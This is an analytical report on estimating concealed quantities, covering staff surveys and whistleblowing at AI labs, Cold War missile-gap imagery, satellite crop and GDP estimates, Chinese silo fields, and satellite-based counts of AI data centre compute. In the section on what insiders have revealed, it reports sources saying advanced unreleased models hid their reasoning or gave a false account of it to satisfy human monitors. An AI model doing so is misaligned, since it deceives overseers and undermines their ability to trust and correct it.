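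Before asking the direct question, the interviewers had asked 943 of the same respondents to toss a coin and say "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". Only "no" voters who got tails, about half of them, would then say "no", so doubling the share of "no" answers gives an estimate of the "no" vote. Among those who answered, 31.6% said "no", implying that about 63% had voted "no". After weighting, the average error across the counties was 4 points, compared with 23.6 for the direct question. A *list experiment*, in which people say only how many items on a list apply to them, had an error of 14.9 points.

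This is an impressive result, but the respondents did not follow the instructions perfectly. When the interviewers asked about a practice toss, 65% of those who answered reported heads. If some people were saying "heads" without tossing a coin, the estimate falls to about 55%, ten points too low but still much more accurate than asking directly. The coin design also protected people less than the die would. Nobody who had voted "yes" was supposed to say "no", so a "no" revealed how that person had voted. The die avoids this by forcing some people to say "yes" and others to say "no".

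It is hard to know how well the technique would work at an AI company. A Mississippi voter risked an awkward moment with a stranger on the telephone, whereas an engineer might risk her career and a great deal of money. She would have to understand why the die protects her, and believe that the researchers were honest and that her employer was not monitoring the call.

### Existing staff surveys

There appears to be no published survey of laboratory staff about undisclosed incidents that uses probability sampling, which gives each person on a list a known chance of selection. Existing surveys cover other topics. For example, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes.

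The closest attempt is an anonymous online questionnaire from AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded in Berlin. Anyone who works at one of six leading developers can take part, and the questions cover awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels for doing so. The respondents are volunteers, so their answers cannot be used to estimate rates among all staff. They do not have to name their employer, which helps protect them but makes it difficult to weight the results by company. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors, a contradiction that nervous employees may notice.

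### How long a shared secret lasts

Outsiders may learn of an incident without a survey, because only one person has to speak publicly. Suppose 50 people know of an incident and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking publicly in a given year. The chance that all 50 stay silent that year is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 64%. Over two years, the chance that at least one speaks rises to about 87%. If only five people know, that chance is about 10% in one year.

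This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Colleagues have the same employer, the same kind of contract and often the same upcoming share sale, so they tend to stay silent for the same reasons. If nobody at nine companies out of ten would ever speak, and each person at the tenth had a 20% chance of speaking, the average would still be 2%, but the chance that a secret known to 50 people gets out within a year would be only 10%.

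OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, had bound more than 500 former employees before one person's refusal to sign exposed the practice, according to a claim that AIWI cites. If even 200 of those people had known about the terms for a year, each with an independent 2% chance of speaking, the secret would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting that year. But their chances of speaking were not independent, because the same agreement and threat to their equity discouraged all of them.

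A year without a leak is weak evidence that there was nothing to leak. Once somebody speaks, others may follow quickly. After Coxon resigned, for example, some AI staff became more willing to press their executives for a pause. Several accounts that appear in the same month may all depend on the first, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

### Proposals for interviews and whistleblowing

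Researchers studying how governments could enforce an AI treaty have suggested more systematic ways to use what staff know. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues were less confident, because a government or company that breaks the rules could confine the knowledge to a few loyal and closely watched people. Their caution seems right, since the rule-breaker decides how many people know and the calculation above depends heavily on that number.

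Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to a building that inspectors control. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Employees would check the company's declarations about their own work on a screen that neither the company nor the inspectors could see. Even an employee who knew of no violation could notice that the company had misstated how much computing their project used. To protect trade secrets, interviews would cover only agreed topics.

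Scher suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can attract false accusations, as payment for refugees' stories can, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. Scher would also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their company is doing no banned research. Working in different divisions makes their knowledge more independent, but they still have the same employer. He also lists lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability.

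Many of these schemes need the developer's cooperation. Without it, an outside body could take tips but could not hold regular private interviews with staff. The schemes also depend on humans doing the research, so if AI systems take over more of it, fewer employees will be able to notice a violation.

### Legal protection

The main existing protection for staff at frontier developers is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. It forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a violation of any law, either to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) notes that it also bans company policies that prevent whistleblowing. But the section does not protect workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and much of what worries AI staff may be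 legal.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. The EU AI Act's whistleblower protections apply from August 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

Both California laws cover reports to the authorities or within the company, so an engineer who told an academic about an undisclosed incident in a survey could not count on their protection. These laws may also change. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that he says would undo most of the leading state AI laws. It is unclear whether the whistleblower clauses would survive.

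### What insiders have revealed

Much of what AI staff have said publicly is about how worried they are. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among AI staff. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter prompted by such concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The number of signatures is a lower bound on how many employees were willing to voice concern, but it doesn't indicate how many incidents they knew about.

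Insiders have also revealed specific facts, usually about things they encountered in their own jobs, such as the exit agreements. At a public hearing in September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the broadest recent account of unreleased models. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted anyone could release them safely. Some sources said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. The number of sources makes these claims more useful, but some sources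 may have been repeating the same internal discussions. Mills gives no model sizes, computing totals or counts of incidents.

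## Aerial and satellite imagery of weapons, harvests and economies

Aerial and satellite photographs let an analyst count objects without information from anyone inside the country. But the withheld figure is usually something the photographs don't show directly, such as the number of missiles ready to fire or the size of a harvest. Estimating that figure from the photographs takes five steps, and each can introduce error.

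1. Find the site. Analysts choose where to look and miss whatever lies elsewhere, which is search error.
2. Identify the object. They may take a factory for a missile base, or a school in Xinjiang for a detention site, which is misidentification.
3. Count. Cloud, decoys and photographs from different dates can all cause a miscount.
4. Convert the count into capacity. A launch pad does not show whether it has a missile, and the roof of a data centre does not show how many chips are under it. A wrong assumption here is conversion error.
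5. Allow for the area not seen. If the unseen part differs from the seen part, the result is extrapolation error.

The last three steps are the usual division of traces by trace rate, with a conversion into capacity added:

estimate = objects counted × capacity per object ÷ share of the relevant area seen

In an invented example, analysts count 12 launch pads in photographs that cover a quarter of the likely area, and they believe half of all pads have a missile. They estimate 12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 24 missiles. If they wrongly assume every pad has one, the estimate doubles to 48, even though they counted the pads correctly.

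### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have organised mass production. Many American politicians came to believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in these weapons.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, traces how American intelligence tried to count Soviet missiles. Analysts had not identified a single operational base when they made their first detailed forecast of launchers, in an estimate approved in February 1960. The low end of the forecast was based on one factory making the missiles, and the high end on two. The table shows how the forecasts changed and lists the Air Force's higher figures separately. For August 1960, the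 main estimate is the one favoured by the director of the CIA.

| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961, main estimate | Launchers in mid-1963, main estimate | Launchers in mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | – | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | 250 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 | 91 |

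American analysts made the later count by reviewing the whole Soviet programme in the 1960s with far better photographs. The early forecasts for 1961 were wrong by a factor of 35 or more, so this count can serve as ground truth for them, even though it is not fully independent of the methods it tests.

The main mistake was to infer deployment from testing. The Soviet Union kept test-firing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts assumed it meant to build a large force. But the SS-6 was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for something smaller. Analysts could not detect this decision from test flights, because the Soviet Union was also using the rocket for its space programme.

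Parkinson and Potter note that the dissents in the August 1960 estimate suited the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast 200 launchers by mid-1963. Their forecast was much closer to the truth, though the same bias could have made it too low in another case.

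### When finding nothing is evidence

The CIA's *Annex to the Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel* (1959) records that in August 1959 a panel of outside experts advised the agency's director that only photography from the U-2 spy plane could reliably locate Soviet missile sites. By the following summer, the planes had found no operational base. How strongly this suggested that none existed depended on how much of the Soviet Union they had photographed.

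The CIA's *Visual-TALENT Coverage of the USSR in Relation to Soviet ICBM Deployment* (1960) put U-2 coverage since January 1959 at 7.5% of Soviet territory. Excluding swamps, high mountains, permafrost and other unsuitable land raised this to 13.6%, but the planes had photographed only 3.6% of the eight regions where analysts most expected missiles. The CIA thought railway coverage was the most meaningful measure because the SS-6 missile depended on railways, and the U-2 had covered 8.5% of the track in those eight regions. Western travellers had ridden on about a third of Soviet railways in the same period, but the CIA estimated that they had made useful observations along only about 7% of the track.

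If ten bases lay at random along the railways in these regions, the chance that photographs of 8.5% of the track would miss them all is 0.915^10, or about 41%. With only two bases, the chance would be about 84%. Finding nothing was therefore only about twice as likely with two bases as with ten, and the CIA had good reason to call the lack of results "not surprising". If the photographs had covered half the track, the chance of missing every base would have been about 0.1% with ten bases and 25% with two, making finding nothing about 250 times as likely with two.

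Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, used the American missile programme as a guide and estimated that a large Soviet one would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Analysts could explain the lack of photographic evidence by the U-2's small coverage, but it was harder to explain why so large an effort had left so few other signs. In a footnote to the CIA's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army similarly argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army was right about the number, and Inlow's reasoning shows that it had a case even before the photographs improved.

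The Air Force concluded instead that the bases existed and American intelligence was missing them. It kept its own list of suspected sites, which it was slow to share. When a joint working group reviewed about 95 locations in the spring of 1960, it confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed none as probable and four as possible, could not decide about twelve, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

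On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile bases, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. By June 1961 analysts still could not confirm any base beyond the test range. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) suggested that either poor coverage and Soviet secrecy had hidden the bases or the Soviet Union had built few of them. The CIA said it could not be sure which was right, but still estimated 50 to 100 launchers at 10 to 15 complexes.

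### The revised count

Photographs from the Corona satellites settled most of the argument. The first successful mission, in August 1960, returned film with less detail than the U-2's but covering a much larger area. By September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the land where ICBM bases were most likely, according to the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The photographs showed only one candidate, at Plesetsk in the north-west. If ten operational complexes had existed, 50% coverage should have captured about five, and the chance of capturing one or none was about 1%.

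This calculation depends on interpreters recognising a base when they saw one, which they did not always do. Construction at Plesetsk began in 1957, but interpreters did not firmly identify the site as a missile complex until a satellite mission in 1962.

The September estimate illustrates all five steps. Analysts had positively identified three complexes under construction and a possible fourth. Two of the four had never been on a list of suspected sites, and many sites that had been listed turned out to contain no missiles. The analysts identified the new sites by comparing their launch pads with a simplified pair at Tyuratam. At Yur'ya, the most advanced site, they counted eight launchers in four pairs.

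How the photographs were converted into a count of launchers mattered most. The analysts concluded that the new pads were for a smaller missile that would not be ready until the second half of 1962, so they did not count the eight launchers at Yur'ya in the force that could fire in 1961. The Air Force had seen the same photographs but thought that the Soviet Union could adapt such pads for the SS-6, which was one of its reasons for estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

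To account for the area not seen, the CIA estimated 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for little beyond the test range and one base, perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure allowed for a few more bases that nobody had detected. Even the low figure was above the later count of four, but the forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the later count of 91.

Other evidence besides the photographs contributed to the change. In the spring of 1961, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, had told his handlers that the great ICBM force was a bluff. Data from Soviet test launches also showed that new missiles were on the way. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovsky's word alone would not have been enough, which seems right, since he could have been mistaken or under Soviet control.

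Better coverage did not always lower the numbers. The same CIA estimate also covered shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. Interpreters found about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union, which supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers. But they had to drop the belief that these missiles belonged to mobile units, because most used fixed sites.

The CIA's *KEYHOLE Coverage of the Soviet Rail Network Through June 1963* (1963) reports that by June 1963 satellites had photographed 96.3% of the network well enough to show a missile complex. This figure applied only to older complexes, because interpreters could not recognise an unprotected complex until about the eighth month of construction, or one with hardened launchers until about the thirteenth. Useful coverage was 41.9% for unprotected complexes begun in October or November 1962 and zero for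 any begun later, so the photographs were not evidence that construction had stopped.

In the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *USSR Rail Line Search for ICBM Activity* (1964), interpreters could call a stretch of railway empty only if the photographs covered 15 nautical miles on each side and were clear enough to give 95% confidence of detecting an ICBM complex. That confidence applied only to complexes that looked like the known types at Tyuratam.

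### The Soviet wheat harvest of 1977

Soviet wheat fields were visible from above but too numerous to count individually, and the Soviet Union published its figures only after the harvest. The United States wanted to estimate the crop for commercial as well as strategic reasons, because in 1972 Soviet buyers had bought huge amounts of American wheat cheaply before traders understood how much they needed.

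The Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE), run by NASA and two other US agencies, tried to estimate the harvest while the wheat was still growing. Erb (1979), in *An Overview of LACIE and the Outlook for Satellite Crop Inventory*, describes how it grew from measuring local acreage in late 1974 to monitoring both acreage and yield on a global scale by 1977. Analysts examined sample areas in images from the Landsat satellites and estimated how much of each was wheat. They scaled this up to a region and multiplied by yield:

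harvest = area under wheat × yield per hectare

The satellite supplied only the first of these. The yield came mostly from statistical models that related past harvests to temperature and rainfall.

In August 1977 the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE) forecast a Soviet spring wheat crop of about 36 million tonnes, around a fifth below normal. Its final estimate for all Soviet wheat that year was about 91 million tonnes, within about 1% of the official figure of about 92 million, although the Soviet Union gave the project no help.

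It may also have been partly luck, because errors in area and yield can offset each other. An area 10% too high and a yield 10% too low give a harvest only 1% too low. *Crop Forecasting by Satellite*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), said that an earlier LACIE estimate for the Soviet Union was close to the actual harvest only because of such offsetting errors. Results were poor for Canadian wheat and for spring wheat on the American Great Plains, where the errors did not offset each other. Spring wheat is hard to tell from barley in a satellite image.

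The official figure is also an uncertain standard for judging LACIE's estimates. Soviet statisticians weighed grain as it came off the combine, with moisture and dirt included, so the usable harvest was smaller. LACIE's yield models were fitted to past Soviet figures and would have reproduced the same overstatement. LACIE may therefore have predicted the official figure very well while overestimating the usable harvest.

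*Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE)*, the project's own assessment, concluded that the technology could monitor wheat in regions like those of the Soviet Union but that other important regions needed more research, which seems fair. Wheat was slightly less than half of the total Soviet grain harvest, however, and the total still surprised Washington in 1977. American forecasters had not expected the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to announce a harvest of only 194 million tonnes, according to Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting*. LACIE was an experiment and did not replace the government's official forecasts. The CIA also had its own models of Soviet grain. These evidently did not help policymakers anticipate large changes every year, but a former agency economist believed that they did help, according to Haines and Leggett's summary in *Watching the Bear*.

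### Night lights and economic growth

An economy cannot be counted from above like launchers or wheat fields, but people use more light at night as they get richer. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), the economists Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil used American weather satellites that had recorded the brightness of almost every inhabited place on Earth since 1992. They compared light with official gross domestic product (GDP) in 188 countries up to 2008, using a regression of this form:

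log(GDP) = ψ × log(light) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes permanent differences, such as a national habit of lighting motorways. The year effect removes anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a switch to a new satellite. That leaves the relation between changes in light and changes in GDP within a country. Henderson and colleagues estimated ψ at about 0.28, so a country whose light grew by 10% typically reported about 2.7% more GDP.

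Henderson and colleagues combined official GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Both are imperfect measures of the same growth, and if their errors are unrelated, an average of the two should be more accurate than either. Light adds little for countries with good statistics, but for countries with poor ones, they gave the official figure and the prediction from light roughly equal weight. If such a country reported 6% growth and the prediction from light was 3%, the combined estimate would be about 4.5%. Their estimates differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year.

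This approach treats errors in GDP as honest mistakes, but Luis Martínez asked whether some were deliberate in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He used data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 and let the relationship between night-time light and reported GDP vary with how authoritarian a country was, as rated by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. If light responds to real growth in the same way under both kinds of government, autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy that reported 5% growth would then have grown by about 3.7%.

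The argument depends mostly on that "if", and critics can challenge it in several ways. The older satellites recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 63, and the centres of large cities already registered 63. A city that doubled its output might show no extra light, so if autocracies had more of their growth in such places, they would look dishonest because of the sensor's limit. The satellites also lacked good onboard calibration, although the year effects should remove much of that problem.

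A more serious difficulty is that the amount of light an economy emits depends on what it produces. A dollar of new housing or shops adds more light than a dollar of software or machine tools, and farming adds almost none, so a country could double its rice harvest and look no brighter. Gas flares at oil wells produce a lot of light that has little to do with how the population lives. Autocracies differ from democracies in all these respects.

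Martínez tested many such differences, including the shares of farming and natural resources in the economy, and none removed the gap. He also found that the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. For example, autocracies poor enough to qualify for cheap World Bank loans, which a country can lose by reporting too much income, showed no gap until they stopped qualifying. A faulty sensor would not produce that pattern, and farming probably wouldn't either.

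The 35% estimate is persuasive as an average across many countries, but it is much less useful for correcting one country's figures, such as China's, because the relation between light and growth varies a great deal from place to place. An autocracy that reports honestly and has a lot of farming could show the same light and reported growth as one that exaggerates its growth and has a lot of industry.

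### China's missile silos

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, announced that commercial satellite images showed about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field, of perhaps 110 silos, near Hami. Analysts at a US Air Force research institute then found a third near Ordos. Together the three fields have about 320 silos. Before building them, China relied on about 20 silos for its older liquid-fuelled ICBMs.

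Analysts succeeded in finding and counting the silos. China had put inflatable domes over the holes, which hid the work inside but made the sites easier to identify, because the same kind of dome had already appeared at a Chinese missile training area. The silos were also about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. Different analysts' counts agreed closely, and the US Defense Department later reported at least 300 silos in the three fields.

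A country may have more silos than missiles, however. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to destroy every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. When the Chinese silo fields were discovered, Lewis suggested that China might be planning something similar. An analyst who assumed one missile per silo would have estimated that China had more than 300 new ICBMs.

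The Defense Department's estimates were much lower. In 2023 it said that China had loaded at least some of the silos but gave no number. In December 2025 it put the number at more than 100, or about a third of the silos that outside analysts had found over four years earlier. This estimate is also unverified, since the department did not publish its evidence and China has never confirmed a figure.

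Counting launchers that are not yet in use has caused some confusion. In early 2023 US Strategic Command correctly told Congress that China had more land-based ICBM launchers than the United States, but the total included empty silos. There was a similar gap in the Soviet programme. In an October 1963 estimate, since published by the State Department, American intelligence had identified about 220 Soviet launchers in various stages of construction, of which it thought only 105 to 120 were operational.

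Most of the Soviet launchers that did not count were unfinished, and later photographs could show when they were complete. A completed Chinese silo with its lid closed looks the same whether it is loaded or empty. A satellite might photograph a missile being loaded, but only if it passes overhead at the right time, and China can wait for cloud or darkness.

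## Imagery, permits and chip sales as measures of AI computing capacity

AI chips are easier to detect from above than missiles in closed silos, because they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Analysts can count this equipment, estimate how much heat it can remove and work back to the number of chips inside. By November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had published such estimates for 96 data centres. Together these data centres had 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of *IT power*, the maximum power their servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting.

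### Finding the data centres

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it matched those at an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

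Warehouses and factories can be as large as data centres, so the analysts look for three features together: cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top; rows of backup generators beside the building; and an electrical substation nearby. Some data centres lack one of these. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of chips. The cooling model does not cover these buildings.

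In the United States, permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the generators. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total power is a rough guide to the site's peak power demand. At the largest AI sites, however, companies increasingly install less generator capacity than the whole site needs.

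Photographs can show whether a company followed the plans in its permits and announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Anyone who relied on the announcement would have predicted too early an opening date. At the Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35, so an estimate based on the permit would have understated the site's power.

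### From cooling units to chips

To build its cooling model, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and related each unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The formula for a whole site is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

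One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry usually assumes that a flow of three gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure implies a capacity of 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W, or about 212 MW. The two estimates differ by less than 1%.

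This result supports the cooling model, but it does not test the estimate of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, well under half the cooling capacity. Heat from power supplies and lighting can hardly account for the difference. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, but the permit does not show how much power the chips draw.

The next step converts power into chips:

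number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that support each AI chip. For servers without detailed specifications, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power draw by a combined overhead factor of 1.74. A site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would therefore have 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,000 chips.

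Because chips differ in speed, analysts express the result in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing capacity. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, then divide by the H100's peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If the 57,000 chips were each twice as fast as an H100, the site would have about 115,000 H100-equivalents. The measure ignores differences in memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

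Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building. Unless a company has disclosed the type, the analysts infer it from estimates of what the owner was buying at the time, and assume that chips enter service about three months after they are sold. This assumption can affect the estimate more than anything measured from imagery, as Epoch AI's figures for the Omaha site show. Each building's computing capacity is the increase in the site's total when that building opens.

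| Building at Google Omaha | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

All five buildings have the same IT power, so the tenfold increase in computing comes entirely from the assumption that Google will install newer chips. Differences in chips also explain why Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power of any data centre but not the most computing capacity. Epoch AI gives it 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

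According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips or how much power the chips use. They appear to have been right about chip type but too pessimistic about power.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it could only compare the model's estimates with reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of these values.

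The second result looks better than it should, because the analysts had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the adjustment. A fairer test would use sites not used in the adjustment. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so a close match does not prove that either figure is right.

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, though, the analysts think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW, or about 41,000 to 80,000 of the 1,000-watt chips. A wrong guess about the type of chip would add to the error.

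Several sources can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, including cooling, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. The analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The narrow range is encouraging, but the site has extensive public documentation, and few sites have six sources.

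Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later found the mistake. A similar mistake that made an estimate 50% too high might not have looked odd enough to investigate.

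If the errors at different sites are unrelated, the 15.1 GW total should be within about 10% of the truth. But the analysts use the same cooling model and similar overheads at many sites, and any bias in those would carry over into the total.

Forecasts deserve less confidence than estimates of finished buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than Epoch AI estimated in November 2026. It also forecast that Meta's Prometheus site would pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. In November, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites by IT power, the smallest of which had 473 MW.

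### Adding up chip sales

Researchers can use chip sales to estimate the world's AI computing capacity without locating data centers. If a manufacturer earns $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it has sold about a million of them. Adding up sales across manufacturers gives a world total. Companies often do not publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's chip-sales database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

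The number of chips sold sets an upper limit on how many chips analysts can plausibly infer from satellite images. If the sites in the images appeared to hold more chips than manufacturers had sold, at least one estimate would be wrong. The same check works for a single company, whose data centres cannot contain more of its own chips than it has acquired. Sales should be somewhat higher than the number of chips in use, since some chips are in transit or storage, or have failed.

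The sales total also shows how much computing capacity the satellite work misses. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Across that interval, the capacity outside the database ranges from just over a quarter to more than twice the capacity inside it.

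The two methods are not fully independent. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its study of xAI's data centres, and its estimate of Amazon's chips partly on its study of Amazon's. It also uses chip ownership to infer what is inside other buildings. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data to avoid circular reasoning. This makes the comparison more useful, but an error in the sales data could still affect both the world total and the estimates for many individual sites.

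Chip sales are harder to track in China, because some chips are smuggled to get around American export controls. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and estimated use of Western cloud services, and got a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million. They did not share their numbers until both had finished.

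The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second depends on an assumption about how many chips were working. The second author estimated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20% of the country's chips were working at any moment, which gives a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (558,000 ÷ 0.20). The author's range for that share was 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The author acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to match.

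### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Chinese data centres are harder to analyse from satellite images, because outsiders have fewer permits and company documents to compare with the images. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *Huawei Horinger*, a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to the study, land clearing began in three zones in October 2023. Two of them later had enough cooling for AI, and the analysts left out the third.

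They also looked for signs that the buildings were operating. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. The analysts saw these smears at Building 1 in June 2025, and water vapour above some of its towers in March 2026. By then Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. They first counted it as operational in May 2026, when its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. These signs show that a building is in use, but not how many of its racks contain chips.

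Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate the campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* says this figure covers four buildings, three of which were operating. It also reports cross-checks of 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators. All three figures describe what the site could support if Huawei filled it.

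To estimate what Huawei had installed, the analysts multiplied capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger development zone. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings to about 217 MW. The three operating in August had 170 MW. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, the analysts inferred about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's.

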